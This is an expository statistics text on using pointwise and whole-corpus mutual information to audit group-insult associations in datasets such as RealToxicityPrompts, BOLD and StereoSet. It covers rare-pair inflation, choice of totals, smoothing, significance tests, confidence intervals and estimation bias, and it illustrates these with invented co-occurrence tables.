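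With real counts, a frequent pair can also score lower than a rare one. In the Wikipedia example in the appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, "information" occurs with "data" 3,982 times and scores 0.09, while "strawberry" occurs with "sugar" 19 times and scores 5.51. An analyst should always print the count beside the PMI, because the score doesn't show how often a pair occurs and because scores from small counts are unstable.

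### Bits, nats and limits

The base of the logarithm sets the unit. With base 2, the score is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio to chance. With the natural logarithm, whose base is about 2.718, the score is in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the score of 3.00 bits for "immigrant" with "illegal" equals 2.08 nats.

Zhang and colleagues give the MI for RealToxicityPrompts in bits but give no unit for the PMI scores. The score of 4.01 for "immigrant" with "illegal" means that the pair occurs about 16 times as often as expected by chance if the unit is bits, or about 55 times as often if it is nats. Bits seem more likely because the MI is in bits, but many programming languages use the natural logarithm by default.

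In the invented table, "immigrant" occurs with "terrorist" 5 times, compared with the 10 expected by chance, so the pair's PMI is −1.00. If a pair never occurs, its PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common fix is positive PMI, which replaces every negative score with zero.

According to the PMI appendix, another reason to discard negative scores is that they are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous. Two words that each make up one in a million words of text would occur together by chance about once in a trillion words, so finding no co-occurrence in a few billion words is not evidence that writers avoid the pair. The problem is smaller for common words, and discarding the negative scores in the invented table would remove six of its nine results.

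PMI also has an upper limit. A pair cannot occur more often than either of its words, so the ratio to chance can be at most 1 divided by the probability of the more common word. In the invented table, "immigrant" and "illegal" each have a probability of 0.1, so the limit for the pair is log₂ 10, or 3.32. "Woman" and "stupid" each have a probability of 0.8, so even if every "stupid" in the table were next to "woman", and no other insult were, their PMI would be only 0.32, about a tenth of the limit for "immigrant" and "illegal".

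The limit also means that, if the published score of 4.01 for "immigrant" and "illegal" is in bits, each word appears in at most about 6% of the co-occurrences that Zhang and colleagues counted. A pair containing a more common word could not score this high.

### Pairs-only and whole-corpus totals

Every probability in the formula is a count divided by a total, and analysts choose that total in different ways. Zhang and colleagues use the number of co-occurrences between listed identity words and listed trait words. Like the 1,000 in the invented table, this total counts only pairs, so it excludes every mention of a group with no listed trait word nearby.

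As a result, the score does not reflect how often writers insult a group. Suppose a corpus of a billion words contains 1,000,000 mentions of group A and 100,000 of group B. The insult list has two words, each of which occurs 50,000 times, and each group occurs within five words of each insult 500 times.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Co-occurrences with each insult | 500 | 500 |
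| Insult words nearby per 1,000 mentions | 1 | 10 |
| PMI with each insult, pairs-only total | 0 | 0 |
| PMI with each insult, whole-corpus total | 0 | 3.32 |

Insult words occur near B ten times as often per mention as near A, but PMI computed with the pairs-only total does not reflect this difference. That total is 2,000 co-occurrences. Each pair makes up a quarter of them, and each word takes part in half. A half times a half is a quarter, so every PMI is 0.

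Using a whole-corpus total restores that difference. Each mention of a group has ten positions around it, and each insult makes up one in 20,000 words of the corpus. By chance, each insult would therefore co-occur 500 times with A and 50 times with B. The actual count is 500 for both groups. This equals the expected count for A but is ten times the expected count for B, which gives B a PMI of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

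That calculation has to include the number of positions the second word can occupy. Church and Hanks divided the counts of both words and pairs by the number of words in the corpus. But their five-word window gave the second word four possible positions after the first, so unrelated words would score about 2 bits instead of 0. They noted that subtracting 2 corrects this. The score for "a" followed by "doctors" then drops from about 1 to about −1, which means the pair is rarer than chance predicts. Their often useful rule of thumb, that pairs scoring above 3 tend to be interesting, applies to the uncorrected scores. After correction, the threshold is 1, or twice as often as chance predicts. The rule can't show whether 4.01 is high under a pairs-only total.

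According to *To Know by the Company Words Keep* (2022), the total number of co-occurrences in a corpus grows in proportion to the window size. Yahia and colleagues used a window of 40 words on either side, so leaving out the correction for window size would add about 6.3 bits to the PMI of a pair of rare words. They compare pairs by subtracting one PMI from another, which cancels any such shift.

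A pairs-only score also depends on which other groups are on the list. If an analyst removes "woman" from the invented table, 200 co-occurrences remain, and "immigrant" accounts for half of them. The number of co-occurrences of "immigrant" with "illegal" expected by chance rises from 10 to 42.5, so the pair's PMI falls from 3.00 to 0.91, even though the text about immigrants is unchanged. Most of the original score came from the contrast with "woman", whose 800 co-occurrences were nearly all with "stupid".

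The negative scores have a similar origin. The counts in each row must add up to the row's total, so the 70 extra co-occurrences of "immigrant" with "illegal" force a shortfall of 70 elsewhere in the row. The score of −2.42 for "immigrant" with "stupid" therefore does not show that writers seldom call immigrants stupid, because the table doesn't give the share of all mentions of immigrants that have "stupid" nearby.

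The textbook example of cherries and computers also uses a pairs-only total, but with an instruction in the appendix to "pretend" that its few words are the only ones that matter. In an audit of prejudice, the missing words matter a great deal. The problem comes from leaving them out, not from counting co-occurrences instead of single words. The researchers in the Wikipedia study also took each word's probability from co-occurrences, but they counted pairs among all the nouns they kept, so a frequently mentioned group has a high probability whether or not insults occur near it.

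The pairs-only total is still useful for showing which insults go with which groups. For example, it can reveal that "terrorist" is concentrated on Muslims and "illegal" on immigrants. It also works for collections such as RedditBias, which leave out the ordinary mentions that a whole-corpus total needs. Finally, it is less sensitive to irrelevant matches. If half the matches for "black" refer to a colour and have no insults nearby, they lower a whole-corpus score by one bit but don't change a pairs-only score.

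That makes it a reasonable choice for Zhang and colleagues' survey, which covers many datasets of different kinds. But the 4.01 then means that "illegal" makes up an unusually large share of the insult words near "immigrant", compared with the other identity words on the list. It doesn't mean that RealToxicityPrompts insults immigrants more often than other groups. To check that, an analyst would need to count all mentions of each group, with or without an insult, and should publish those counts alongside the co-occurrence table.

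### Comparing two groups

Often the real question is whether an insult goes with one group more than with another. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, answer it by subtracting one PMI from another. Call the groups A and B and the insult C. The probability of finding C near A, written P(C | A), is P(A, C) divided by P(A). PMI can therefore be rewritten as:

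PMI(A, C) = log [ P(C | A) / P(C) ]

PMI(B, C) has the same form. Subtracting it removes P(C), the overall frequency of the insult, and leaves:

PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = log [ P(C | A) / P(C | B) ]

The result is the logarithm of how many times more likely the insult is near A than near B. In the invented table, "illegal" makes up 80% of the insult words near "immigrant" and 5% of those near "Muslim". The ratio is 16, and its base-2 logarithm is 4 bits, which matches the difference between the two scores, 3.00 and −1.00.

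The ratio still depends on which total the counts are divided by. Those percentages are shares of the listed insults, so, like any other figure computed only from the listed pairs, they would make groups A and B in the earlier example come out equal. Valentini and colleagues count all the words near each group, not only the listed ones, so their ratio reflects how often a word occurs near the group at all. For groups A and B, it would give the correct 3.32 bits. Corpus size cancels out, and so does the number of positions in the window, as long as both groups have about the same number of words around each mention.

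Their main example uses English Wikipedia and a window of ten words. It compares eight words for women, including "she", "her" and "daughter", with eight words for men. The difference in PMI for "nurse" is 1.3159 nats, so a word near the women's words is 3.73 times as likely to be "nurse" as a word near the men's words. This ratio compares rates rather than counts. If Wikipedia had four times as many words near the men's words as near the women's, "nurse" would still appear slightly more often near the men's words.

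Valentini and colleagues compared these scores with the share of women in a list of US occupations and found a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two scores based on word embeddings did only slightly better, at 0.71. The simple ratio has an advantage for an audit, because an auditor can look up every co-occurrence it counts in the text. An embedding score can also reflect indirect links, such as those between two words that never appear together but often appear near the same other words. Valentini and colleagues also show how to put a confidence interval around the ratio.

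*Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) applies the same log ratio to text that language models wrote for different groups. Each text belongs to one group, so the researchers can compare how often an expression occurs in each group's texts without choosing a window. An analyst could do the same with any corpus already sorted by group, such as biographies of women and men.

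The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. In the invented table, "stupid" makes up 35% of the insult words near "Muslim", 15% of those near "immigrant" and 94% of those near "woman". The score for "stupid" near "Muslim" is therefore 1.22 bits relative to "immigrant" and −1.42 bits relative to "woman". Both figures are correct, so an analyst should choose the comparison group before looking at the scores, and pick one that writers discuss in similar contexts. For "Muslim", "Christian" would be a better comparison than "woman".

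## Telling a real association from a rare coincidence

A single sentence can produce a very high PMI. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 co-occurrences of listed identity words with listed insults, and one of them comes from a novel that describes a Norwegian miser. If "Norwegian" and "miser" occur nowhere else in the table, each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and so does the pair. We would expect 0.001 co-occurrences by chance. The actual count is 1,000 times that, so the PMI is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. In the invented table, "immigrant" and "illegal" co-occurred 80 times, but their PMI was only 3.00 bits.

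### Why rare words reach the top

Two words that each occur once can co-occur either once or not at all, so their PMI is either 9.97 or minus infinity. Nearly all such pairs never co-occur, and an analyst who reads the ranking from the top down doesn't see them. The few that do co-occur, for whatever reason, rank at the top of the list.

More evidence for a pairing can even lower its score. If two words occur only with each other, and do so 10 times in 1,000 co-occurrences, their PMI is 6.64. If they do so 100 times, their PMI is 3.32, a third of the score for "Norwegian" and "miser".

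Many of the words that cause this problem are ordinary. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, sampled words that occurred fewer than five times in half a million words of Reuters news reports, including "meat", "winter", "tall" and "headache". Pairs of words are rarer still. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, counted how often English and French words occurred in matching sentences of Canadian parliamentary debates, using 500,000 sentences in each language. Of the 19.5 million word pairs that occurred together more often than chance predicts, 62% occurred together only once.

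### The top pairs in BOLD and StereoSet

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in BOLD, a set of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia for testing what language models write about different groups. They paired 58 identity words with 178 trait words, such as occupations. The top pairs by PMI, including "him" with "warrior" and "elderly" with "psychiatrist", score above 7, but eight of the top ten occur four times or fewer.

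They call this "rare-event inflation" and conclude that the associations come from a handful of Wikipedia sentences rather than from pervasive bias. That seems right. But they also say the list reveals stereotypes that template datasets often miss, such as "gentleman" with "valet", and they cite "buddhist" with "publisher" as a reason not to treat BOLD as neutral. If that pair is as rare as most of the top ten, one or two articles about Buddhist publishers could account for it.

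In the audit of StereoSet, "muslim" with "passive" has the highest PMI, at 4.00. Gender words account for more than 87% of the co-occurrences, and words for race, religion and profession share the rest. Religious words occur near sentiment words such as "happy" only 4 times, compared with 438 times for gender words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that religious stereotypes in StereoSet are less common but often extreme, but small counts would produce the same pattern without any stereotype.

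The paper doesn't report how often "muslim" and "passive" occur together, but its list suggests that some counts are tiny. Two unrelated pairs, "engineer" with "scientist" and "religious" with "happy", have exactly the same score, 3.261, and such ties are common only when counts are small. The top pair, "muslim" with "passive", may not even reflect a stereotype. StereoSet's crowdworkers wrote a counter-stereotype for each stereotype, so "passive" may come from someone contradicting the idea that Muslims are aggressive.

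### Adjusting the score

Analysts have several ways to stop rare pairs from dominating a ranking. The table below applies them to three pairs from an invented set of 1,000 co-occurrences between ten identity words and twenty insults. "Immigrant", "woman", "illegal" and "stupid" have the same counts as before, and rarer words, including "Norwegian" and "miser", make up the rest. The number of co-occurrences is in brackets.

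| Score | "Norwegian" with "miser" (1) | "immigrant" with "illegal" (80) | "woman" with "stupid" (750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 9.97 | 3.00 | 0.23 |
| PMI, minimum count of 5 | removed | 3.00 | 0.23 |
| PMI after adding 0.5 to every count | 4.64 | 2.94 | 0.34 |
| Discounted PMI | 2.49 | 2.93 | 0.23 |
| Positive PMI | 9.97 | 3.00 | 0.23 |
| Normalised PMI | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 15.8 | 358 | 402 |

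The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of co-occurrences. A minimum of five would remove eight of BOLD's top ten pairs and leave every other score unchanged. It can also hide real associations, mainly for small groups. Writers seldom mention these groups, so even an insult that accompanies half of the mentions may not reach the minimum. Analysts who set a minimum should list the identity words that drop out, because their absence from the results is not evidence that the text treats those groups well.

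Smoothing adds a small number, such as 0.5, to every cell of the table before computing PMI. Adding 0.5 raises the count for the Norwegian miser from 1 to 1.5. "Norwegian" has twenty cells in its row, so its total rises from 1 to 11, while the total for "miser" rises from 1 to 6 and the grand total from 1,000 to 1,100. The ratio to chance falls from 1,000 to 1.5 × 1,100 / (11 × 6), which is 25, and the PMI falls to 4.64, still higher than the score for "immigrant" with "illegal". Adding 2 to every cell instead would reverse the order, with 2.29 for the Norwegian miser and 2.77 for "immigrant" with "illegal", so the ranking depends on the number the analyst picks.

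Smoothing can also create associations between words that never occur together. Suppose "coward" occurs once in the table, with a group other than "Norwegian". After smoothing, "Norwegian" with "coward" has a count of 0.5 and a PMI of 3.06, which is higher than the PMI of "immigrant" with "illegal".

Discounting shrinks the score when the counts are small. A common version uses the pair's count, c, and the count of the rarer of its two words, m:

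Discounted PMI = PMI × c/(c + 1) × m/(m + 1)

For the Norwegian miser, both fractions are a half, so the score falls to a quarter of 9.97. For "immigrant" with "illegal", both are close to 1. The discount ranks these two pairs sensibly, but it shrinks too quickly as counts rise. Two words that each occur three times, always together, keep a score of 4.71. Zhang and colleagues suggest discounting for BOLD, where pairs with three or four co-occurrences might well stay near the top. A discounted score also can no longer be converted into how many times as often as chance the two words occur together.

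Positive PMI doesn't help here, because it changes only the negative scores and the misleading ones are high.

### What normalising changes

Normalised PMI divides the score by its maximum for a pair that occurs that often:

Normalised PMI = PMI / −log₂ P(x, y)

Normalised PMI is 1 when two words occur only with each other, 0 when they are independent, and −1 when they never occur together. "Norwegian" with "miser" scores 1.00, so normalising doesn't solve the problem of rare pairs. It mainly raises the scores of common pairs. "Woman" with "stupid" has 8% of the PMI of "immigrant" with "illegal", but 67% of its normalised PMI.

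Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) tested this on photographs instead of text in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*. They used Open Images, a collection of pictures with labels such as "woman", "bike" or "long hair", many of them assigned by software. For each label, they measured its association with "woman" and with "man" and ranked the labels by the gap. With plain PMI, no label in the top 100 occurred in more than 10,551 images. With normalised PMI, the top 100 ranged from labels with 34 images to one with 270,748, and the fifteen labels most skewed towards "woman" included both "Long Hair", with 56,832 images, and "Dido Flip", a hairstyle with 140.

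Aka and colleagues prefer normalised PMI because a common label with a moderate gap deserves attention too. This is a good reason to use it alongside PMI in an audit, since a moderately skewed insult that occurs thousands of times may matter more than an extremely skewed one that occurs twice. But normalising doesn't make the results for rare terms more reliable. The normalised top 100 still included a label that appeared with one of the two identity labels in only one image.

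Rare words fill the top and bottom of a ranking because their scores vary more, not necessarily because their scores are higher on average. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) found that the difference in PMI between words for women and words for men does not clearly depend on a word's frequency. This is compatible with what Aka and colleagues found, because the gaps for rare words can scatter widely in both directions without changing their average.

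### The log-likelihood ratio

The log-likelihood ratio, which Dunning introduced to the study of text, measures how strong the evidence for an association is. It uses four counts. In the example, "immigrant" occurs with "illegal" 80 times and with other insults 20 times, "illegal" occurs with other groups 20 times, and the remaining 880 co-occurrences involve neither word. If the two words were independent, the four counts would be 10, 90, 90 and 810. The formula compares each observed count, O, with its expected count, E:

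G² = 2 × the sum of O × ln(O / E)

The result is 358 for "immigrant" with "illegal" and 15.8 for the Norwegian miser. One sentence is weak evidence, however surprising its words are.

Dunning tried the statistic on 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank to find pairs of adjacent words that are associated with each other. "The swiss" ranked first, with 110 occurrences, followed by "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". He also ranked the same pairs with the chi-squared statistic, an older measure that needs reasonably large counts. Eighteen pairs tied for first place, including the misspelled "sees posibilities", and all but one of the eighteen occurred only once. Of the 2,693 pairs he analysed, only 11 were common enough for the chi-squared test, and all of those contained "the".

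However, a large G² doesn't mean a strong association. "Woman" with "stupid" scores 402, more than "immigrant" with "illegal", even though the pair occurs only 1.17 times as often as chance predicts. Moore points out that G² grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. Ten times as much text with the same proportions has ten times the score, so an analyst can't use G² to tell which of two corpora has the stronger association. G² is also high for pairs that occur much less often than chance predicts, so the analyst has to check the direction separately.

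G² can also overstate the evidence for very rare pairs. Statisticians usually convert it into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the words were independent. If "Norwegian" and "miser" each appear only once in 1,000 co-occurrences, and they appear together, G² is 15.8, which standard tables convert to a p-value of about 0.00007. The true probability is 1 in 1,000, about fourteen times higher. Fisher's exact test calculates this probability directly by adding up the chance of every count at least as high as the observed one. People once avoided the test because the arithmetic was slow. Moore ran it on his whole corpus in 67 minutes, compared with 57 for the approximation, and saw no reason to settle for the less accurate method.

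A sensible procedure is to use Fisher's test to decide which pairs have enough evidence behind them, and then rank those pairs by PMI.

### Confidence intervals

A test can show that an association probably exists without showing how strong it is. For that, an analyst needs a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the counts reasonably well. Valentini and colleagues give one for their ratio, which compares how likely an insult is near one group with how likely it is near another. If the insult occurs a times near the first group and b times near the second, the 95% interval is:

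ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

The full version has two more fractions under the square root, one for each group, to account for all the other words near it. Those words usually number in the hundreds of thousands or more, so these fractions are tiny.

Groups A and B from the earlier example show how much the counts matter. Each insult is ten times as likely near B as near A, and it occurs 500 times near each group. The square root is 0.063, so the interval runs from about 8.8 to 11.3. If the insult had occurred only 5 times near each group, in the same amount of text, the ratio would still be ten, but the interval would run from about 2.9 to 35. Insults would still very probably be more common near B, but the counts would be too small to tell whether they were three times or thirty times as common.

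The width of the interval depends mostly on the smaller count. With 500 co-occurrences for one group and 5 for the other, the interval still extends from about 4 to 24 times. Adding more text about a majority therefore does little to improve a comparison with a small minority.

Similar arithmetic gives a rough interval for a single PMI, because most of the uncertainty comes from the pair's own count. The published PMI of 4.01 for "immigrant" with "illegal" in RealToxicityPrompts means the words occur together about 16 times as often as chance predicts, if the unit is bits. The interval would be about 15 to 18 times with 400 co-occurrences, but about 6 to 43 times with only 4. Zhang and colleagues don't give the count, which readers need to judge the estimate. It is probably not tiny, because "illegal immigrant" is such a common phrase.

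In *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023), the final version of their 2021 paper, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues tested whether this kind of uncertainty matters in practice. They used English Wikipedia and a collection of film and television subtitles, left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences, and added 0.5 to the co-occurrence counts because the ratio is undefined if one count is zero. When they compared the scores with women's share of US occupations, giving less weight to occupations with wide intervals reduced the noise from uncertain scores and raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.79 in Wikipedia and from 0.66 to 0.81 in the subtitles. But the same weighting slightly lowered the correlation for first names in Wikipedia, from 0.78 to 0.75.

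A lack of statistical significance is not evidence of fairness. In Wikipedia, "nurture" had a statistically significant gender gap, but its less common synonym "nourish" did not. An analyst who had looked only at "nourish" could not have known whether there was no gap or too little data to detect one. Valentini and colleagues recommend pooling synonyms and variants to raise the counts, but pooling insults hides which word is responsible for the score.

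### Testing thousands of pairs

The 58 identity words and 178 trait words in the BOLD audit make 10,324 possible pairs. If all of them were independent and the analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, about 500 could pass by chance, and a list of the ten most striking pairs would contain only coincidences. Fewer pairs would pass exact tests on rare words, because whole-number counts often keep the true error rate below 5%.

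In Moore's corpus of 500,000 English-French sentence pairs, 17,379 English words and 22,512 French words each occurred in only one sentence pair. These words form about 391 million possible word pairs. Although the two words in any given pair have only a 0.000002 chance of falling in the same sentence pair, chance alone would produce about 782 matches. Moore found 19,312, so roughly 4% of them were coincidences. That share is low because the sentences were translations of each other, and a rare name in the English usually appears in the French as well. No such mechanism links rare identity words to rare insults, so the share of coincidences in an audit is likely to be much higher.

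The strictest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For BOLD, a pair would need a p-value below about 0.000005. This makes even one false result unlikely, but it also discards many real associations.

Valentini and colleagues used a milder method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false results among those that pass. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a cutoff equal to 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. For example, the 200th of 10,324 p-values has a cutoff of about 0.001. The analyst then finds the last p-value within its cutoff and accepts that pair and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted pairs should be coincidences.

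The guarantee can fail under some kinds of dependence between tests, and tests on a co-occurrence table are dependent because the pairs share words. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction allows for any kind of dependence by making every limit stricter. For a table of BOLD's size, the limits become about ten times stricter.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) combined these tools in a study of 650,000 stories that 23 language models wrote in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and software recorded which other attributes the model added. The researchers first used Fisher's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to find related attributes, such as income and education. They then tested individual pairs of values with the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction and kept only pairs that occurred at least twice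 as often as chance predicts (a PMI of at least 1 bit). This left 1,580 associations. The minimum ratio is useful because even a trivial association can be statistically significant in a data set this large.

Their results also suggest that a very high ratio deserves suspicion even after it passes a test. Among the associations that human raters judged harmful, the largest ratio was 116.7, between child characters and asexuality, and it appeared in only one of the 23 models. The six associations that appeared in all 23, including the one between low income and basic education, had ratios between 2.6 and 4.7. An association that recurs in many independent sources is better evidence of a general pattern than one with a much higher ratio in a single source.

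Any correction for multiple testing must count every word pair the analyst examined, including those left out of the report. Trying several co-occurrence windows or word lists and keeping the most striking result also adds to the number of tests.

### Copied pages and prolific writers

All these tests and intervals treat each co-occurrence as independent evidence. Dunning acknowledges that words in a text are not independent, though he says the dependence falls off quickly with distance. Copying violates the assumption far more severely. Hundreds of websites may carry the same news agency story, and a forum may repeat a user's signature under every post.

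Suppose the 500 co-occurrences for group A are 5 sentences, each copied 100 times, and the same is true for group B. The formula gives an interval of 8.8 to 11.3 times. But only 5 people wrote something about each group, so the interval should be the one for 5 co-occurrences, 2.9 to 35 times. Correcting for multiple testing doesn't fix this, because the copies make the p-values far too small before any correction is applied.

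The first remedy is to remove duplicates, including near-duplicates that differ only in a headline or a date. This still leaves cases where one person insults the same group in 300 differently worded comments. An analyst can limit that person's influence by reporting how many documents, authors or websites contain a pair, alongside its count of co-occurrences. Three hundred co-occurrences reflect a common habit if they come from 250 authors, but not if they all come from one.

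Removing duplicates is not always right, however. If a language model trains on 100 copies of a page, the full count may describe its training text better, but the deduplicated count is better evidence of how people write. An audit can report both, as long as it bases its intervals on the deduplicated count.

The most general remedy is to resample whole documents, a form of the bootstrap. After removing duplicates, a program draws documents at random from the corpus until it has as many as the original. It puts each one back after drawing it, so some documents appear more than once and others not at all. It then recounts the pairs, computes the PMI, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the interval.

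This works because all the co-occurrences in a document enter or leave the sample together. If a pair occurs once in each of 20 documents, its count in a sample will usually fall between 12 and 29. If all 20 occurrences are in one long document, about 37% of the samples will miss that document and contain no co-occurrences of the pair. The ordinary formula would give both pairs the same interval. Where one author or website contributes many documents, the program should sample by author or website instead of by document.

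## Computing mutual information for the whole corpus

Mutual information (MI) is easy to calculate from the PMI scores, but it doesn't measure how often writers insult anyone. The estimate is also too high when the counts are small.

### The formula

MI is the average of the PMI scores, with each pair weighted by its share of the co-occurrences:

MI = the sum over all pairs of P(x, y) × log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

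In the invented table of 1,000 co-occurrences, the pair "immigrant" and "illegal" has a share of 0.08 and a PMI of 3.00, so it adds 0.08 × 3.00 = 0.240 bits to the mutual information. The table below gives each pair's contribution.

| | illegal | terrorist | stupid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigrant | 0.240 | −0.005 | −0.036 | 0.199 |
| Muslim | −0.005 | 0.155 | −0.042 | 0.108 |
| woman | −0.036 | −0.042 | 0.172 | 0.094 |
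| Total | 0.199 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.40 |

The MI for the whole corpus is 0.40 bits. The pair "woman" and "stupid" adds more to this total than "Muslim" and "terrorist" because it occurs much more often, although its PMI is only 0.23 compared with 2.58. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which causes trouble in a list of PMI scores, but it adds nothing to the MI.

We can read the 0.40 as how much knowing the identity word helps us guess the insult. In this table, the uncertainty, or entropy, about which of the three insults appears in a co-occurrence is 0.92 bits. Knowing the identity word lowers it by 0.40 bits, to 0.52.

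Dividing each row total by the group's share of the co-occurrences shows how much that group's mix of insults differs from the overall mix. The difference is 1.99 bits for "immigrant", 1.08 for "Muslim" and 0.12 for "woman", and MI is the average of the three, weighted by those shares. Any audit should report the separate figures, because the average does not show which group is responsible for it.

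### A difference in mix, not in frequency

Zhang and colleagues' formula for MI uses the pairs-only total, so it measures only how the mix of trait words differs between groups among the co-occurrences that exist. It doesn't measure whether words for groups tend to appear near words for traits throughout a dataset, which is how they interpret a high MI.

In the earlier example, insult words occur near group B ten times as often per mention as near group A, but MI is zero because each of the two insults on the list makes up half of the total for both groups. In a second corpus, writers might insult two groups only once in a million mentions, but always with "liar" for one group and "coward" for the other. If the two groups have equally many co-occurrences, MI is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two groups. By the survey's interpretation, the second corpus would be more prejudiced than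 the first, even though it is nearly harmless.

Switching to the whole-corpus total doesn't fix this. The listed pairs are a tiny fraction of that total, so their probabilities don't add up to 1 and the sum is no longer an average. The sum can even be negative, which a true MI never is. For example, if every listed pair occurred half as often as chance predicts, every PMI would be −1 and every contribution to the sum would be negative.

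An analyst who wants a true MI that responds to insult frequency can add a column for mentions with no listed insult nearby. For groups A and B, that column would hold 999,000 and 99,000 mentions, assuming no mention has two insults nearby. The MI is then 0.0015 bits. This reflects the tenfold difference in insult rate between the groups, but it is tiny and hard to interpret because almost every mention falls in the new column. Reporting the rates directly, as one insult word per 1,000 mentions of A and ten per 1,000 mentions of B, is much clearer.

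### How a high PMI fits with a low MI

In RealToxicityPrompts, the PMI of "immigrant" with "illegal" is 4.01 and the MI is 0.044 bits. If both figures are in bits and use the same total, together they limit how common the pair can be.

Let p be the pair's share of all co-occurrences, and e the share expected by chance, which is p × 2^(−PMI). The pair itself adds p × PMI to the MI. But if one pair occurs more often than chance predicts, others must occur less often, and they subtract something. The other pairs have a combined share of 1 − p, where chance predicts 1 − e. They subtract the most they can, taken together, if they all fall short by the same proportion, and then their combined contribution is:

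(1 − p) × log₂ [ (1 − p) / (1 − e) ]

This is never lower than −1.443 × (p − e), where 1.443 is the number of bits in a nat. Putting the two parts together gives:

MI ≥ p × PMI − 1.443 × (p − e)

Replacing e with p × 2^(−PMI) and solving for p gives the limit:

p ≤ MI / [ PMI − 1.443 × (1 − 2^(−PMI)) ]

With an MI of 0.044 and a PMI of 4.01, the denominator is 2.66, so "immigrant" with "illegal" makes up at most about 1.7% of the co-occurrences. By the same reasoning, the two pairs that Zhang and colleagues call extreme, "immigrant" with "illegal" and "Muslim" with "terrorist", together make up at most about 1.8%. If the PMI scores are in nats, the limit for "immigrant" with "illegal" falls to about 1.0%.

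The survey gives no counts for this dataset, so the limit can't be converted into a number of sentences. It would allow at most 16 co-occurrences of "immigrant" with "illegal" in a table of 1,000 co-occurrences, and at most about 165 in a table of 10,000.

An MI of 0.044 is compatible with a severe pattern for a small group, because MI weights each group by its number of co-occurrences. Suppose "immigrant" takes part in 1% of all co-occurrences, and "illegal" is the listed word in half of those. The pair then makes up only 0.5% of the total, well within the limit. An MI of 0.044 does rule out pairings this strong throughout the whole table.

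MI and PMI can also move in opposite directions. Removing "woman" from the invented table lowers the PMI of "immigrant" with "illegal" from 3.00 to 0.91, but raises the MI from 0.40 to 0.52 bits. "Woman" contributed 800 co-occurrences with a mix of insults close to the overall mix, which lowered the MI.

### Why small samples score too high

If writers chose insults without regard to the group, the true MI would be zero. In a finite sample, the counts would still differ slightly from their expected values. The estimated MI is zero only when every count matches its expected value exactly, and positive otherwise, so these errors nearly always push the estimate above zero.

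For example, the single sentence about a Norwegian miser has a PMI of 9.97 and a share of 0.001 in a table of 1,000 co-occurrences, so it adds about 0.01 bits. A hundred such coincidences would add about one bit.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error. MI equals the entropy of the identity words, plus the entropy of the insults, minus the entropy of the pairs. A sample tends to look more concentrated than its source, because it misses some of the rarer possibilities, so each estimated entropy is too low. For a variable with K possible values and a sample of N, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats. With R identity words and C insults there are R × C possible pairs, so the entropy of the pairs has by far the largest shortfall. Since the formula subtracts that entropy, the estimated MI is too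 high by about:

(R − 1) × (C − 1) / (2N) nats

For the invented table, the expected error is 4/2,000 nats, or about 0.003 bits, which is trivial compared with 0.40. The error matters more when the association is weak or the table is large. Bâ gives the example of a car insurer's table with three age groups and four levels of claim, where the true MI is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the expected error is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value. Bâ recommends correcting the estimate for samples of up to 200 and considers the error negligible from 500, but at 500 the formula still gives 0.006 nats, more than half of the true MI in that example. The sample needed depends on the size of the table and the true MI, so no fixed sample size is safe.

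The word lists in an audit are far longer than an insurer's list of categories. For BOLD, Zhang and colleagues used 58 identity words and 178 trait words and reported an MI of 0.983 bits. They don't give the number of co-occurrences, so the table below uses three assumed values.

| Assumed co-occurrences | MI expected from chance alone (bits) | Reported MI minus chance (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.46 | −0.47 |
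| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 20,000 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

BOLD has 23,679 prompts of six to nine words each, so the total number of co-occurrences is unlikely to be far above 20,000. If there were 10,000, the formula would predict nearly three-quarters of the reported MI even for independent words. Zhang and colleagues describe the 0.983 as "non-trivial leakage", but without the total, nobody can tell how much of it reflects a real association between the words.

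The MI of 0.044 bits for RealToxicityPrompts, though small, has the same weakness. If each list had 20 words, about 5,900 co-occurrences would produce an MI of that size by chance alone. The survey doesn't report the list lengths or the number of co-occurrences.

### Where the correction breaks down

Subtracting the expected error works well when every cell of the table has a reasonable expected count. The BOLD table has 10,324 cells, so with 10,000 co-occurrences the average expected count would be below one. Word frequencies are also very uneven, so most cells would be far below that average and a few far above it. A cell with an expected count of 0.01 adds only about a tenth of the error that the formula assumes, so the formula's 0.73 bits could considerably overestimate the error.

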